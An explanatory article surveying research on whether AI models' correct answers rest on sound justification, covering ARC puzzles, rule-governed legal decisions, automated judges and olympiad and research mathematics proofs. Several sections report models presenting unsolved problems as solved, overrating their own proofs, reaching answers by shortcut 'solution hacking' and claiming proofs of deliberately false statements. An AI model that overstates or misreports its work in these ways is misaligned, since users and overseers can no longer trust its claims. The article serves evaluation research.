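| o3's rule | Tasks | Correct grid |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 275 | 264 (96%) |
| Unintended | 137 | 76 (55%) |
| Incorrect | 65 | 23 (35%) |

This argument against the unintended rules is partly circular, because the answer key follows the intended rule. If the designers had meant "second-lowest of the rarest colours", the people who chose the middle colour would sometimes have been wrong instead.

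Still, a solver who knows that a person designed the puzzle has some reason to expect a simple rule about objects and positions. ARC was designed on a similar assumption, that a simple combination of basic concepts is a better description than a complicated one. If this background knowledge counts as evidence, many of the unintended rules were poorly supported. In that case, o3's gap in justification lies between 6% and 27%, and the three categories are too coarse to narrow the range.

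### Does the rule go with the grid?

All of this assumes that the rule a model states is related to how it made the grid. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule accurately described its grid. With text input, it did in 98.1% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's, and the figures for images were also above 90%. They call this faithfulness, but a rule can accurately describe a grid without being the one the model used to make it. In the middle-colour task, Claude's grid matched its frequency rule, but it would have matched "take the middle colour" just as well.

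Wrong grids are more informative, because a wrong grid that follows exactly from a strange rule is unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if every mismatch in o3's text runs was among its wrong grids, about nine in ten wrong grids would still have matched their stated rules. So o3 was probably not just attaching plausible rules to unrelated answers, although a match can't show that the rule produced the grid.

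In a small follow-up, Beger and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on the public evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, both with the usual ten digits and with symbols such as "!" and "&" in their place. The model scored 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs with digits, and 63.2% and 67.1% in two runs with symbols. The puzzles were otherwise identical, so the score depends on the encoding. Beger and colleagues suspect that models have overfitted to the digits through training on ARC tasks, and may be using numerical shortcuts. Rows of punctuation might also be harder for a model to process. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would separate the two explanations better, because it would break any rule about numerical order while leaving the format familiar.

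### Newer models

The three models whose rules the team sorted date from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the sorting on models from 2026. *PotARCin* comes closest. It tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models on 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Besides solving the puzzle, a model had to do five more things with the rule:

- write it as a Python program
- judge whether new pairs of grids follow it
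- invent a pair that follows it
- repair a faulty pair
- work back from an output grid to a possible input

GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five further tests on only 38% to 58% of them. Some of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five, since a model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time.

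The Python program is the closest thing to a stated rule. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a correct grid in 87.6% of attempts and a correct program in 66.8%, so at least 24% of its correct grids were for puzzles where its program failed. The same calculation gives at least 13% for GPT-5.4 and 11% for Gemini. On 50 newly written puzzles, Claude got 64% of the grids right but only 25% of the programs.

These figures aren't directly comparable with o3's 27%, because a program had to work on hundreds of examples while a grid had to be right only once, and the model wrote the two in separate conversations. *PotARCin* also marks programs against the designers' rule, so a program that fits all the demonstrations can still fail. *PotARCin* acknowledges this problem for the test in which models judge new pairs.

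*PotARCin* also concludes that models often contradict a rule they have written down correctly. When a model had written a correct program but got one of the other tests wrong, the program was consistent with the wrong answer in only 21% of cases. A low figure is nearly inevitable here, since a correct program should conflict with a wrong answer. The overall error rate for models with a correct program is more useful. Based on the published counts, they got 7% of judgments about new pairs, 16% of invented pairs and 10% of the backward problems wrong. The inconsistency is therefore real but fairly modest, and because each test took place in a fresh conversation, the model couldn't see the program it was contradicting.

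*Reasoning Like Humans* (2026) reports a similar weakness. In preliminary tests on ConceptARC, high-performing models were much less reliable at the intermediate, concept-level steps than at final answers.

More test grids can also expose a bad rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on ConceptARC's 16 concepts, with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Ambiguous puzzles probably don't explain much of this gap, because reviewers checked every puzzle twice and corrected the faulty ones. Careless execution might explain some of it, since a model that had the right rule but slipped on one grid in twenty would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. The researchers scored the grids but didn't classify any stated rules, and they deliberately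 used open-weight models, which leaves out the strongest systems.

Mondorf and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations per puzzle, using them to train a small vision model, VARC. With three demonstrations per puzzle, VARC solved all ten test grids in 2% of puzzles. With 24, it did so in 58%, more than any of the large models managed with three. More training data would help a small network in any case, but this improvement would also be expected if three demonstrations are consistent with several rules and further ones rule out most of them.

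## Rule-governed decisions: correct verdicts with incomplete grounds

In ConceptARC the solver has to guess the rule, so people can reasonably disagree about whether a guess was justified. The rules for deciding a benefit claim are already written down, so someone who knows them can list in advance what a full justification has to mention. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) used such lists to grade the reasoning behind 86,784 decisions by language models.

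The benchmark has four kinds of case, adapted from earlier datasets. Models answer questions about policies, draw inferences from contracts, apply administrative regulations, and decide whether basketball transactions comply with the league's rules. Each prompt supplies the facts and the rules, so answering requires no prior knowledge of the law.

### A claim rejected for the wrong reason

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the word *warrant* for the general statement that allows a step from facts to a conclusion. In his example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. Zhao and colleagues use the word more broadly, for all the stated support that links rules and evidence to a decision.

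In the opening example, a claimant has missed a deadline, but a valid waiver excuses this. The claim fails anyway because the loss isn't covered. One reasoning trace bases the rejection on the deadline. Another accounts for the waiver and bases the rejection on the lack of coverage. Both would get full marks against an answer key, but a claimant who hears only about the deadline will produce the waiver and expect to be paid.

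Citing a real rule doesn't guarantee that the answer is well justified. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a US federal rule for a 30-day limit on appeals. The rule exists and is on topic, but its next paragraph allows 60 days when the federal government is a party. Someone who only checked that the citation was genuine would miss this exception.

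### From a reasoning trace to a label

Six models answered 904 prompts sixteen times each, and every response consisted of a reasoning trace and a separate final decision. Zhao and colleagues graded the responses in two steps.

First, GPT-5.6 Sol read the trace and listed its claims: the rules it used, its judgment on each condition, the evidence, and how it combined the judgments. GPT-5.6 Sol could see the task but not the reference judgments or the separate final decision, and its instructions were to leave gaps and errors as they stood. Then an ordinary program, with no language model in it, compared the list with a reference warrant on five points:

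- rule use: each judgment relies on the rule that governs it
- conditions: the response states every required judgment, and each one agrees with the reference
- evidence: the supplied material supports the judgments
- aggregation: the response combines all the required judgments by the right logic
- outcome: the final decision matches the answer key

Some cases have more than one acceptable justification. For a response $\tau$ to a case $a$, the completeness label is

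$$W(\tau, a) = \bigvee_{w \in \mathbb{W}(a)} \ \bigwedge_{\ell} R_\ell(\tau, w)$$

where $\mathbb{W}(a)$ is the set of reference warrants and $R_\ell(\tau, w)$ is 1 if the response passes check $\ell$ against warrant $w$. The large $\wedge$ means "and", and the large $\vee$ means "or". A response is therefore complete if it passes all five checks against at least one reference warrant, and it can't pass some checks against one warrant and the rest against another.

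The *correct-answer warrant gap* is then

$$\text{CWG} = \Pr(W = 0 \mid \hat{y} = y,\ C = 1)$$

where $\hat{y} = y$ means that the decision was correct, and $C = 1$ that the first step produced a usable list of claims, which it nearly always did. This is the gap among correct answers from earlier, with a complete warrant as the test of justification.

### The gap in six models

| Model | Correct | Complete warrant | Gap | Gap without aggregation check |
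|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7% | 66.6% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% | 63.5% | 25.4% | 22.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7% | 56.3% | 28.9% | 22.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4% | 47.9% | 36.7% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 49.1% | 26.1% | 48.8% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 43.9% | 10.7% | 76.7% | 73.6% |
| Mean | 69.4% | 45.2% | 40.2% | 35.7% |

The 40.2% mean weights all the models equally, including the smallest DeepSeek model, which got fewer than half the cases right. Pooling all the correct answers would give about 35%.

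All six are open-weight models, and none was close to the frontier when the study came out. In each family the larger model had the smaller gap, and the two most accurate models had the smallest gaps overall. A frontier model might therefore do considerably better, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test one as a decision maker. A closed model that doesn't return its reasoning would also be hard to grade this way, a problem ARC Prize had with GPT-5.5.

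Among the correct responses with incomplete warrants, 44.5% failed the rule-use check, 41.6% the aggregation check, 33.9% the evidence check and 32.3% the conditions check. These figures add up to more than 100% because 35.9% of the responses failed at least two checks.

For the contract and transaction cases, Zhao and colleagues also varied how much irrelevant text surrounded the relevant passages. Adding a few misleadingly similar passages made almost no difference, but adding longer stretches of the original document lowered the share of complete warrants by 6.7 points on average.

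### Errors in the labels

Human reviewers checked 360 of the automatic labels and agreed with 84.2%. They agreed with 92.7% of the "complete" labels, but the pipeline recognised only 78.5% of the warrants that the reviewers considered complete. It was therefore much more likely to reject a complete warrant than to accept an incomplete one.

This inflates the gap, and we can use the review to estimate roughly how much. Out of 100 correct answers, the pipeline labels about 60 complete, and reviewers would confirm about 55 of those. If these 55 are only 78.5% of the truly complete answers, about 71 are complete and the gap is 29% instead of 40%. The same correction would lower Qwen3.5-27B's gap from 25% to 11%. It assumes that the review's error rates hold for every model and for the whole collection, which is doubtful because the reviewers worked from a stratified sample. Still, the gap for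 the better models could easily be half the size reported in the table.

The reviewers could see the reference warrants, so their agreement doesn't show that the references are right. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), readers checked an AI-built answer key for 60 rule-based cases and reached a different outcome in 18. In the disagreements the researchers inspected, the readers had usually found a second clause that the key omitted. For example, one application passed the rule on transformer capacity but failed an eligibility clause in a later regulation. Zhao and colleagues took their references from existing datasets, so those references may have a much lower error rate. Such errors could widen or narrow the gap, because a response that omits the same clause as the reference would pass, while one that relies on that clause would fail.

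### Judges that miss the gaps

Most users have no reference warrant to compare with, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether automatic evaluators could identify incomplete warrants without one. They gave seventeen existing evaluators the prompt, the trace and the decision, and measured how well the evaluators' scores separated complete warrants from incomplete ones.

The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $s^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen complete warrant and $s^-$ that of a randomly chosen incomplete one, then

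$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

A judge that always scores the complete warrant higher gets 100%, and a coin toss gets 50%.

Among correct answers, Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored highest of the seventeen models at 57.69%. All seventeen scored near chance, so luck probably contributed to its top score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.44%. Llama-3.1-70B accepted nearly everything and caught only 11% of the incomplete warrants.

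GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher, at 70.19%, when the test mixed correct and wrong answers. However, a wrong answer always counts as having an incomplete warrant, so a judge can score well just by recognising wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues also trained a scorer that was given only the prompt and the decision. It scored 67.31% on the mixed set and 51.86% on correct answers alone. A good score on a mixed set is therefore very weak evidence that a judge can assess reasoning.

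The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges because their instructions allowed harmless omissions, while the labels require every ground in the reference. Some apparent failures may be disagreements about the standard, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

Other studies, however, suggest that the judges do have a blind spot. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a derivation missing the rule that connects its premises to its conclusion. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it, apparently because they filled in the rule themselves. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 accepted an incomplete definition and supplied the missing part in its own reasoning. *C2-Faith* (2026) found that when the judge o4-mini wrongly accepted an altered step, it tended to use phrases like "directly follows"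 without really checking the step.

Good style can also hide incomplete grounds. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which includes writing a ruling. The human examiners remarked that the highest-scoring ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully." An automatic grader gave too much credit for length and legal style.

### Models judging their own bad reasons

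A simpler test is to have a model write a bad justification on purpose and then judge it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) did this with ten models in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. In one test, a model had to answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation without hinting that it was wrong. The prompt's example was that two plus two is 4 because adding them "gives five due to carrying the extra unit". In a separate prompt, the same model then had to say whether the answer was right but the reasoning incorrect or misleading.

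The models said yes 79% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so Mancoridis and Hitzig rescale the result to (0.79 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o recognised all of its wrong explanations, while GPT-5 recognised only 47%. When the instruction was instead to leave out a key step, the models called the explanation incomplete only 46% of the time, which is −0.08 after rescaling.

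The models were much better at noticing a false reason than a missing one, which fits the weak results on RGDT-Bench. But nobody independently checked whether the explanations had the flaws the instructions asked for. For example, GPT-5 was told to give an incomplete reason for diagnosing a girl's knee problem. It listed her age, the injury, the location of the pain and several other signs, then judged the explanation complete. This counts as a failure, although GPT-5 may have written a decent explanation. A model that always answered yes would also get a perfect score on both tests.

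### Training on warrants

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) notes that developers typically train reasoning models on whether the final answer is correct, without supervising the quality of the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues tried training on warrants instead, but only for a reward model, which scores responses, and not for the models making the decisions.

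Two copies of Qwen3.5-9B were trained on the same responses, one to predict correct decisions and the other to predict complete warrants. Among correct answers, the decision-trained model separated complete from incomplete warrants with an AUROC of 58.87%, compared with 69.24% for the warrant-trained model, averaged over three training runs. At the chosen threshold, the decision-trained model caught 21% of the incomplete warrants. The warrant-trained model caught 34%, but it also rejected 16% of the complete ones.

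This is a clear improvement, but two thirds of the incomplete warrants still got through. The practical benefit was also small. When each reward model picked the best of sixteen responses, the pick had a complete warrant 60.7% of the time with warrant training and 59.5% without, compared with 51.0% for random choice.

The warrant-trained model may also have learned patterns from the labelling pipeline that have little to do with good reasoning. For example, it could favour any trace that lists every condition just before the decision. A developer who used it to train a decision-making model might improve that model's reasoning, or might only teach it to list conditions at greater length.

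### Leaving out a ground and not having one

A model that gives an incomplete warrant may have had all the grounds and not written them down, and the prompts didn't consistently ask for every ground. The standard can also be harsh, as one of Zhao and colleagues' examples shows. The decision had to be negative if a contract contradicted at least one of three conditions. gpt-oss-120B judged all three correctly, found that the contract contradicted one, and concluded that the decision was negative. The reasoning is valid, but the pipeline labelled it incomplete because the last step didn't mention the other two conditions.

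Human graders disagree about such cases too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares gradings of a Thai bar-exam answer that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section. One examiner wrote that the reasoning omitted the section, while another called it "implicit but not named."

The objection is strongest for the 32% of incomplete responses that failed only the rule-use check and the 9.5% that failed only aggregation. Because the rules are in the prompt, a model could easily apply one without mentioning it. Dropping the aggregation check, as in the last column of the table, still leaves a mean gap of 35.7%.

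The objection doesn't apply to responses that state something false. Of the 4,187 correct responses with incomplete warrants, 1,237 contained a wrong judgment about a condition, while only 391 left a condition out. Those 1,237 are roughly one in ten of all correct answers, before allowing for label errors, and a fuller write-up wouldn't have corrected their wrong judgments. Zhao and colleagues also graded the reasoning trace, where a model has less reason to be brief than in a final answer, although it can still rely on something it never writes down.

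Changing the case would help show which grounds a model used. In the waiver example, a tester could edit the policy to cover the loss and leave the missed deadline and the waiver unchanged. A model that rejected the claim for lack of coverage should now approve it, even if its first answer never mentioned coverage, while a model that relied on the deadline would reject it again. RGDT-Bench has no test like this, because all its versions of a case have the same correct decision.

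## Mathematics: from final answers to proofs

Zhao and colleagues had to piece together a model's justification from its reasoning trace. In mathematics, the model can be asked to write the justification itself, as a proof. A proof sets out the steps from the assumptions to the conclusion, so an expert, and sometimes a computer program, can check each one. In early 2025, models with nearly perfect scores on contests that mark only final answers could prove very little at the next level of competition. A year later, the best models were writing nearly perfect olympiad proofs.

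### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) asks for whole numbers from 0 to 999, which a program can mark. Students who do well can go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for six full proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) mentions a reported score of 99.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini on the 2025 AIME. The model earned 19% on that year's USAMO.

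The USAMO figure comes from Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?* They began testing within hours of the problems' release, so that the problems couldn't be in the training data. Each of 11 models tried each problem four times. Four judges marked the proofs out of seven, with two judges on every problem. All four had been on a national olympiad team or in the final stage of selection for one.

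The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 12.6 of the 42 points, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 scored 9.1 and o4-mini scored 8.0. The other seven models scored under 5%.

USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, so o4-mini's score would probably have dropped even if nobody had looked at the reasoning. Problem 5 gives a cleaner comparison. It asks which positive whole numbers $k$ make

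$$\frac{\binom{n}{0}^k + \binom{n}{1}^k + \cdots + \binom{n}{n}^k}{n+1}$$

come out whole, whatever positive whole number $n$ is. Setting $n = 2$ gives $(2 + 2^k)/3$, which is 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 for the first four values of $k$. Anyone who tries this will guess that the answer is the even numbers. That guess is right, and an answer key would give it full marks. The hard part is proving that every even $k$ works for every $n$, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven on this problem.

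Flawed logic was the most common error. o3-mini often dismissed essential steps as trivial, and several models generalized patterns from a few small cases without proof. The models also almost always presented the problem as solved, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't solved it. On problem 5, QwQ derived that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then boxed only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single boxed answer.

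### Proof scores since then

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which also requires proofs. Edwards (2025) reported in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* that OpenAI published its claim before the date the organizers had requested. The blogger Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's model used no tools, and one of its developers posted the proofs online, where anyone could check them. Google DeepMind wrote in the title of its announcement that its system had "officially" reached the gold standard.

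The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in November with its own model and had mathematical experts assess the model's proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report the scores in *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, including some from the USAMO study. The researchers arranged for the official jury of the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, to mark six sets of AI solutions. For USAMO 2026, they used three language models as graders, then had people review every solution.

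| Contest | System | Score | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 30% | outside experts |
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | gold-medal level | OpenAI |
| IMO 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | 83.3% | experts reporting to DeepSeek |
| Putnam 2024 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | 98.3% | experts reporting to DeepSeek |
| Putnam 2025 | DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale with DeepSeekMath-V2's harness | 86% | official jury |
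| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | MathArena |

The 86% is the most trustworthy of the high scores, because the official jury awarded it on new problems. It would have placed the system among the top three human participants. The 2024 Putnam problems had been public for about a year when DeepSeek published its result. MathArena's reviewers started from marks the language models had already given, which may have influenced them. Six problems are also too few to rank models reliably, but a rise from 30% to 98% on the same contest is much too large to be noise.

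The gap between final-answer and proof scores has closed only for the best models. GPT-5.5 scored 92% on MathArena's final-answer problems, slightly below its proof score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% on final answers and 47% on the USAMO proofs.

Automatic grading also improved. In 2025, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while human judges gave them 0.9. On the 2026 proofs, GPT-5.4's scores for the three models in a published comparison were within one percentage point of the reviewed scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro still graded far too high, giving Claude's proofs 66% when the reviewed score was 47%.

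### Does rewarding answers improve the reasoning?

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a program rewards the attempts that end in the right answer. This could make the model reason better or just guess better. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a metric, CoT-Pass@K, to distinguish the two. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

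The usual metric, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts has the right answer. CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt as a success only if the reasoning is right too. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ of them succeed, the standard estimate for either metric is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{K} \Big/ \binom{n}{K}$$

Suppose two models each make eight attempts at a problem, and $K$ is 4:

| | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning | Pass@4 | CoT-Pass@4 |
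|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 1 | 98.6% | 50.0% |
| Model B | 3 | 3 | 92.9% | 92.9% |

Model A scores higher on Pass@4 but much lower on CoT-Pass@4. Pass@$K$ is especially unreliable when $K$ is large. A thousand random guesses at an AIME question have a 63% chance of including the correct answer.

The study used five mathematics benchmarks to compare Qwen2.5-32B before and after answer-based training. Before this training, the model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. The study concludes that rewarding right answers encourages correct reasoning, which makes sense because sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning. However, the reasoning was checked by a fairly small language model. It checked each attempt several times, and the study reports results for attempts that passed at least one check, most checks or all of them, but repeating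 a check doesn't help with errors the checker can't detect.

### Training on proofs

Shao and colleagues found that models rewarded for correct final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted invalid proofs as valid. DeepSeek therefore rewarded the proofs themselves, in several steps.

Experts scored a sample of AI-written proofs. A rigorous proof got 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. DeepSeek then trained a *verifier*, a model that lists the problems in a proof and predicts the experts' score. If the experts gave $s$ and the verifier predicted $s'$, its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$.

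A verifier can earn this reward in full by correctly predicting that a proof deserves 0, even if it justifies the score with errors that aren't there. DeepSeek addressed this with a second model, the *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. Adding its judgment to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-verifier also judged that quality.

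Next, DeepSeek trained a model to write a proof and then assess it. Leaving out a term for formatting, the reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the score the model gave itself, and $m$ the quality of its self-assessment. A model that writes a fatally flawed proof and calls it perfect gets nothing. If it identifies the flaw accurately it gets 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore gains by admitting errors, but gains more by fixing them.

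Finally, the verifier and meta-verifier labelled new proofs automatically, and these labels were used to train a better verifier. In the last two training rounds, the automatic labels replaced human labels entirely. For the hardest contest problems, the finished model started with 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 checks or the model had completed 16 rounds of revision.

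Zhao and colleagues trained only a model that scores responses on their warrants, whereas DeepSeek also trained the model that produces the arguments. DeepSeek's method plausibly explains much of DeepSeekMath-V2's success, but it doesn't show how OpenAI trained GPT-5.5.

### Shortcuts on science questions

Most science benchmarks still grade only final answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers that a model reached by a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or searching through numbers, instead of by a valid derivation. They call this *solution hacking*. A method doesn't count as solution hacking just because it differs from the reference solution. Trying every case doesn't count either, as long as the solution shows that no case is missing.

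They collected 3,528 solutions from eleven models to contest and research-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and used a panel of language models to find the shortcuts. Among correct answers, the panel flagged 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 21.0% of GPT-5.5's and 44.1% of those from the much weaker GPT-4.1. Shortcuts were more common on harder problems. The panel flagged 2.2% of all solutions to easy problems, 28.3% for contest problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions.

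These percentages don't measure only a lack of justification. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root to estimate their size, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied sequences of primes until one matched. The match proves the answer because a number has only one prime factorization, but Ren and colleagues count the method as a shortcut because it skips the intended number theory. As with the unintended rules in ConceptARC, an unexpected method can still be well supported. Most of the flagged solutions, however, rely on guessed formulas or guessed answers, which are usually much harder to defend.

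The percentages may also be too high for the stronger models. On a set of solutions that experts had labelled, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Errors at those rates make the reported percentages too low only where shortcuts are common, though Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds. If 10 solutions in 100 were shortcuts, the panel would catch about 6 and wrongly flag about 15, reporting 21% instead of 10%. The 2.2% on easy problems shows that false alarms are sometimes less frequent than this, so the true rates are hard to estimate.

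Ren and colleagues got better evidence by changing the prompt. They told three of the strongest models not to use shortcuts and let them say they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest version of the prompt, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. Of the 8.2 points lost, 4.8 had come from answers that the panel considered shortcuts and 3.4 from answers it considered sound. The models rarely replaced a forbidden shortcut with a derivation, which suggests that they usually didn't have one.

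A model can make an error in its reasoning and still have a valid argument for its answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that contained an error but ended in a correct answer. In 22 of them, the model had corrected the error, abandoned the line of thought that contained it, or made it in a side claim or calculation that didn't affect the conclusion. The other two lacked a valid argument for the answer.

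### Steps that a model would reject

ProofGrid, a benchmark by Arkoudas and Batzoglou, removes both the shortcuts and the human graders. Its problems use abstract logic, so there is no subject matter to remember, and models write proofs in a very simple formal language that a program can check. The program allows small notation errors and finds the first real error. On one basic proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%, but no model could solve the hardest tasks.

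Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often use a step in a proof that they would reject if they saw it by itself. For example, a model might argue in the middle of a long proof that A must be true because B is true and A implies B, but say that A doesn't follow when asked about that step separately. They also describe explanations that contradict themselves and verdicts that change halfway through a response. Some of this is probably carelessness in long outputs, since they found that models often plan a proof well and then make mistakes carrying it out. Whatever the cause, a model that can judge a step correctly may not apply that judgment when it writes a proof.

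MathArena's BrokenArXiv test reveals a bigger problem. Its designers take a result from a recent research paper, alter it so that it becomes false, and ask a model to prove it. The model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it can't prove it. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports these scores beside those for USAMO 2026:

| Model | USAMO 2026 proofs | Didn't claim to prove a false statement |
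|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

This resembles the test of reversing a juror's evidence. If a model claimed to have a proof only when it had one, it would stop making the claim once the statement was changed to a false one. Asking for a proof does push models to try for one, and research mathematics is harder to judge than an olympiad problem. Still, GPT-5.4 wrote almost perfect olympiad proofs and claimed to have proved about six in ten false statements, so its claim to have a proof is weak evidence that it has one.

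### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Lean is a programming language for proofs. If a Lean proof passes the check, its formal conclusion follows from its formal assumptions, no matter who or what wrote it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. Writing such proofs was very hard for models until recently. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 proved only 17% of the research results on MathArena's Lean benchmark.

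On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

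A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that one of the three had a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and that the other two used a construction that depended on it. Lean is designed to catch this sort of error. The seventeen manuscripts are a small share of the 722, but they reflect only the problems found in one day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and considered seven relevant, and only one of those seven had a Lean proof.

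The release contains two quite different kinds of justification. If a result has a Lean proof, readers mainly have to check the statement, but for the other results they have to check the whole argument, and some of the writing makes this nearly impossible. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague of the writer couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

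Expert review can also work when the author cooperates. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the company sent the proof privately to mathematicians and that nine researchers signed a 19-page companion paper. OpenAI has been less open about its late-October claim to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the 1,147-page proof is with a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it's correct before they release it. Until then, outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the claim.

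Even a Lean proof may not verify the argument in the paper that comes with it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a paper and Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code doesn't match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but the written proof still needs to be checked separately.

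### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that a theorem is true, but not that the system found the theorem through that reasoning. In Lehrer's example, a lawyer has a sound argument for his client's innocence but is convinced of it by tarot cards.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that, for an earlier set of results, the model found the arguments, people used the model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model wrote the Lean proofs only afterward. The Lean files are therefore good evidence for the theorems but rather poor evidence of how the model discovered them.

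How a model reached a correct result affects what we can infer about its ability. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that it had found existing papers that solved them. The solutions were real, but they were evidence of skill at searching the literature rather than at proving theorems. The Navier–Stokes result is in dispute for a related reason. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. Checking the proof can't settle this, because the proof would be equally valid either way.

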